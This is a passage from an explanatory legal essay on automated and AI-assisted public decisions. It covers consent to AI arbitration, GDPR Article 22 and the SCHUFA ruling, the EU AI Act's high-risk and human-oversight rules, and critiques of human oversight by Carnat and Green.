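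People also consent to a specific procedure. Those who use the AAA's tool agree that a machine will draft the decision and a human arbitrator will review it. If the arbitrator signs the draft without reading it, the parties haven't received what they agreed to and will struggle to prove it. LaPaglia made this kind of complaint because he had agreed to an arbitrator and thought he had got a chatbot instead.

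None of this applies to most of the decisions in the earlier cases. Loomis did not agree to a risk score, and a Nevada claimant can't take her appeal to another state. The government's power over them doesn't come from their agreement about the case, so it needs another justification, and that need leads to the demand for someone who can answer for the decision.

People who sign because they have little choice fall between the two companies and the claimant. According to Bloomberg Government, the AAA expects its tool to expand into consumer and employment disputes. Employers often put arbitration clauses in job contracts, and a clause could name the AI arbitrator. A warehouse worker who accepts such a clause on her first day hasn't chosen an AI arbitrator as freely as the two companies did. Legislators could require that such consent come after the dispute arises, when she knows what is at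 stake and can refuse without losing the job offer. Companies that prefer the AI arbitrator could still choose it.

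## European Union limits on automated decisions

Where consent means little, as with state benefits, the law can limit automated decisions instead. Two European Union (EU) laws do this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that machines make alone, and the AI Act regulates some systems that help people decide. Both laws depend on a distinction between advice and decisions, but they define it differently.

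Suppose an officer in an EU country handles applications for housing benefit. A program trained on past applications estimates whether each applicant qualifies and recommends granting or refusing the benefit. The officer officially makes every decision and can overrule the program, but she accepts 98 percent of its recommendations.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing housing benefit is significant enough, so the officer's case depends on whether her approval keeps the decision from being solely automated.

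There are three exceptions. A machine may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, she must at least be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human step in.

A benefits office would need the third exception, since it has no contract with applicants, and someone who can't pay her rent can't freely refuse consent. A parliament can easily provide it. German administrative law, for example, allows a fully automated decision if a statute permits it and the official would have had no discretion. Article 22 therefore allows a machine to decide benefit claims, but only if a legislature openly authorises it. If the program uses health data, for instance to assess a disabled applicant's needs, the applicant must also have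 explicitly consented, or the law must serve a substantial public interest.

### When a credit score is the decision

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, reported negatively on her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, much as Northpointe had done with COMPAS. It added that its customers made the decisions, which would mean that Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

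The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected this view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the consumer's credit score is too low. The Court of Justice held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

Otherwise, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of her score. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have had no duty to explain it, because only the lender would have counted as making a decision. The lender generally would not know how the score was calculated.

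The Court of Justice also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. That would help people like most Robodebt recipients, who never appealed. Where a national law authorises automated decisions, the court expects the law's safeguards to include the same rights to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision that apply when automated decisions are based on a contract or consent.

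### Two officers who approve 98 percent

Mondaq asks what "draws strongly" means in practice. The answer depends partly on how often an officer approves recommendations, but also on which ones the officer rejects.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended grants | 900 | 900 |
| Grants she approves | 900 | 880 |
| Recommended refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals she approves | 80 | 100 |
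| Share of all recommendations approved | 98% | 98% |

Officer B refuses every applicant the program recommends refusing, and so follows it even more closely than the banks in the SCHUFA case followed the credit scores. Officer A overrules one recommended refusal in five. A court would have good grounds for treating the program's output as the decision in B's office, but much weaker grounds in A's.

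The court's test was whether the score played a "determining role", and a score can play that role inside one office as easily as between two. The test could therefore apply to the benefits office, even though the ruling was about two separate companies and the office both runs the program and employs the officer. The office could fairly reply that this arrangement lets an applicant know whom to ask for an explanation.

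European data protection authorities said in 2017 guidance that a decision is still solely automated if a person approves it without reviewing it. If officer B approves refusals without opening the files, Article 22 probably applies to her office, regardless of how the SCHUFA ruling affects it.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new Article 22 would allow automated decisions under certain conditions instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi feared that automated decisions would become the default in hiring, credit and access to services.

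The member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi found that an early compromise text appeared to have dropped them. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes changes on AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, but none to Article 22.

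The European Parliament still has to agree its own position before the two sides negotiate. It should do so in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the EU adopts a change, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

### Which public uses are high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 resembles product safety law. It puts most duties on a system's provider, who develops it, and some on its deployer, who uses it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, many of which Annex III lists by intended purpose.

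The list covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and systems used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution. It also covers systems that help other public authorities assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It includes some police tools for predicting reoffending, and systems that help examine asylum and visa applications. A tool like Nevada's would be high-risk as a benefits system even if an appeals referee did not count as a judicial authority.

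The list omits the drafting of regulations and the scoring of bids for public contracts. The Act also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging. Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind, including such programs.

A system on the list can still escape the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome. To qualify, it must do one of four things:

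- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing a person's assessment;
- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A program that predicts whether an applicant qualifies for housing benefit almost certainly profiles her, because it evaluates her economic situation. Its provider therefore can't avoid the duties by describing the output as preparation for the officer's decision.

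Preparatory work is harder to define in court. A tool that sorts documents by date would qualify, but a summary can change the result by omitting a detail, such as the customer's remark on page 212 in the supermarket case. The provider assesses whether its own product is exempt, though it must document its reasons and the authorities can later disagree. Carnat warns in *Automation as Delegation of Power* that systems with a large influence on judges could be exempted, since "material influence" is difficult to measure and researchers know little about how AI-written text affects judicial reasoning.

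General chatbots such as ChatGPT create a different problem, because nobody sells them specifically for deciding cases. Carnat points to a rule that gives a deployer the duties of a provider if it puts such a system to a high-risk use. An individual judge could hardly carry out those duties, so Carnat thinks they should fall on the public authority that introduced the tool, such as a justice ministry. That solution works less well when an intern in a judge's chambers uses ChatGPT without permission, since no authority introduced it.

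### What human oversight has to include

According to recital 61 of the AI Act, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but does not create a duty by itself. No article of the Act bans AI judges as plainly.

The binding rule is Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

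- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

A separate article makes deployers choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

Article 14 mainly concerns what the housing officer is able to do, so a program with a clear "reject" button, a list of known weaknesses and a warning about automation bias might satisfy it even if she never rejects anything. The article does not set a minimum time per file or a rate of disagreement that would prompt an inquiry. The office's duty to support her could be read to include giving her enough time, and she would have a good argument if the office expected her to finish a file every two minutes.

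The Act makes up for some of this with duties before and after the decision. Before using the program, the office must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover the risks to applicants, how the office will arrange human oversight and how people can complain. The office must also tell applicants that it uses the program. Someone harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the program's role and the main elements of the decision.

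This right to an explanation, in Article 86, also covers decisions in which a person played a real part, so officer A's applicants would have it as well as officer B's. Carnat argues that the explanation should include how far the official used her freedom to disregard the program. A refused applicant would find it useful to learn that officer B had approved every refusal the program recommended that year.

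### The wait until December 2027

The EU postponed the high-risk duties for systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The member states gave their final approval on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, notes that the Act's risk-based structure stayed intact. But until 2 December 2027, no court has to meet Article 14's requirements, and the right to an explanation probably adds little because it depends on the same high-risk classification.

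Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to courts in civil and administrative cases, and a parallel directive has a similar rule for criminal justice. But data protection authorities can't supervise courts' judicial work, so a litigant would usually have to raise the issue on appeal. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits.

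The most important duties are older ones that don't mention AI. National law generally requires a judge to hear the parties and give reasons, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a fair trial before an independent court. A judge who signed a chatbot's draft without reading it could break all of these rules.

### Generative AI as a delegation of power

Carnat argues that generative AI in courts can hand over public power even when no law does so. She builds on the American law professor Danielle Citron, who argued in 2008 that automated government systems amount to delegated rule-making because whoever turns a law into code decides what it means in practice. Language models add the risk that judges will trust them as they would an expert, because they write fluently and seem to reason, even though they also invent law. Responsibility can then shift from the people who built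 and used the tool to the tool itself.

Since the *Meroni* ruling of 1958, EU law has stopped EU institutions from delegating broad discretion. The legal scholar Herwig Hofmann concludes that a law giving power to an automated system must settle the essential points and can't leave the system to balance basic values. Carnat thinks the limits must be stricter for courts, because people go to court to challenge other automated decisions.

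If the housing program wrongly refuses an applicant and the officer approves the refusal, the applicant can take the case to a judge. If the judge then relies on an AI summary that leaves out the payslip the housing program missed, the applicant has had two official decisions without any person looking at the payslip. Carnat connects this to the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter, which requires an independent judge and reasons that the losing side can contest. A summary from a private supplier can weaken both without anyone noticing. A national court cannot easily treat this as purely an EU matter, because the EU treaties require effective legal protection from any court that may have to apply EU law, which is practically all of them.

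Carnat uses "delegation" broadly. Textbooks and clerks also influence judges, but people don't usually say that a judge who follows a textbook has delegated power to its author. A judge who reads the file and rejects half of an AI summary still makes the decision. Carnat partly accepts this. She argues that a system's effect depends more on how people use it than on its autonomy, and that delegating a task doesn't remove anyone's responsibility for it. Her argument is strongest when the judge can't tell what the AI left out, because the judge may then have given up part of the decision unintentionally.

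Carnat finds gaps in the AI Act but would still rely on it to turn these principles into duties for suppliers, courts and regulators. She especially emphasizes training judges to understand how AI output can influence them. The 2026 amendments weakened the Act's general duty on AI training. According to EACCNY, that duty does not guarantee a defined level of competence.

### Green's objection to human oversight

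Ben Green thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that required such oversight or restricted decisions made without it. He found that people oversee algorithms badly. They often accept wrong advice and reject good advice, and explanations don't reliably help. Oversight rules also give agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools. An agency can admit that its program makes mistakes and promise that an officer will catch them, and the officer then looks responsible for any she misses.

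The housing office example shows how weak that promise can be. Suppose the program is wrong in 100 of its 1,000 recommendations. An officer who rejects 20 lets at least 80 mistakes through, even if every rejection is correct. If the program is wrong in only 20 cases, she could catch every mistake with the same number of rejections. The office can't tell which is true unless someone has independently measured the program's errors.

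Some judges in the bail studies did better than Green suggests, which is a good reason to keep the judge. But those results don't show that a benefits officer with hundreds of similar files would do as well, and experiments on AI drafts have mostly measured speed and quality, not whether reviewers catch a mistaken result.

Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it requires the provider to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, so it doesn't rely on the officer alone. Carnat cites Green's warning about scapegoats and wants responsibility shared among everyone who builds, buys and uses a system. Green also objected that a rule against "solely" automated decisions invites agencies to add a token human. The SCHUFA ruling, which came a year after his article, made that a less reliable way around Article 22.

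A third reply is that a person can do more than catch errors. An applicant may want to explain why her income fell in March, and an officer can listen and ask questions. But this is a reason for applicants to talk with the officer, and the housing applicants never do if the officer sees only the program's recommendations.

Green does not want to leave machines unsupervised. He would require an agency to justify a tool in writing before adopting it. The AI Act's rights assessment partly meets this requirement, since the agency must describe its oversight in advance but doesn't have to prove that the oversight works.

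The office could test this fairly cheaply. Airports check their security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A benefits office could similarly add 50 test applications with wrong recommendations to the officer's caseload, making sure that none affected a real person. If she approved 45 of them, the office would know that her signature was not a reliable safeguard.
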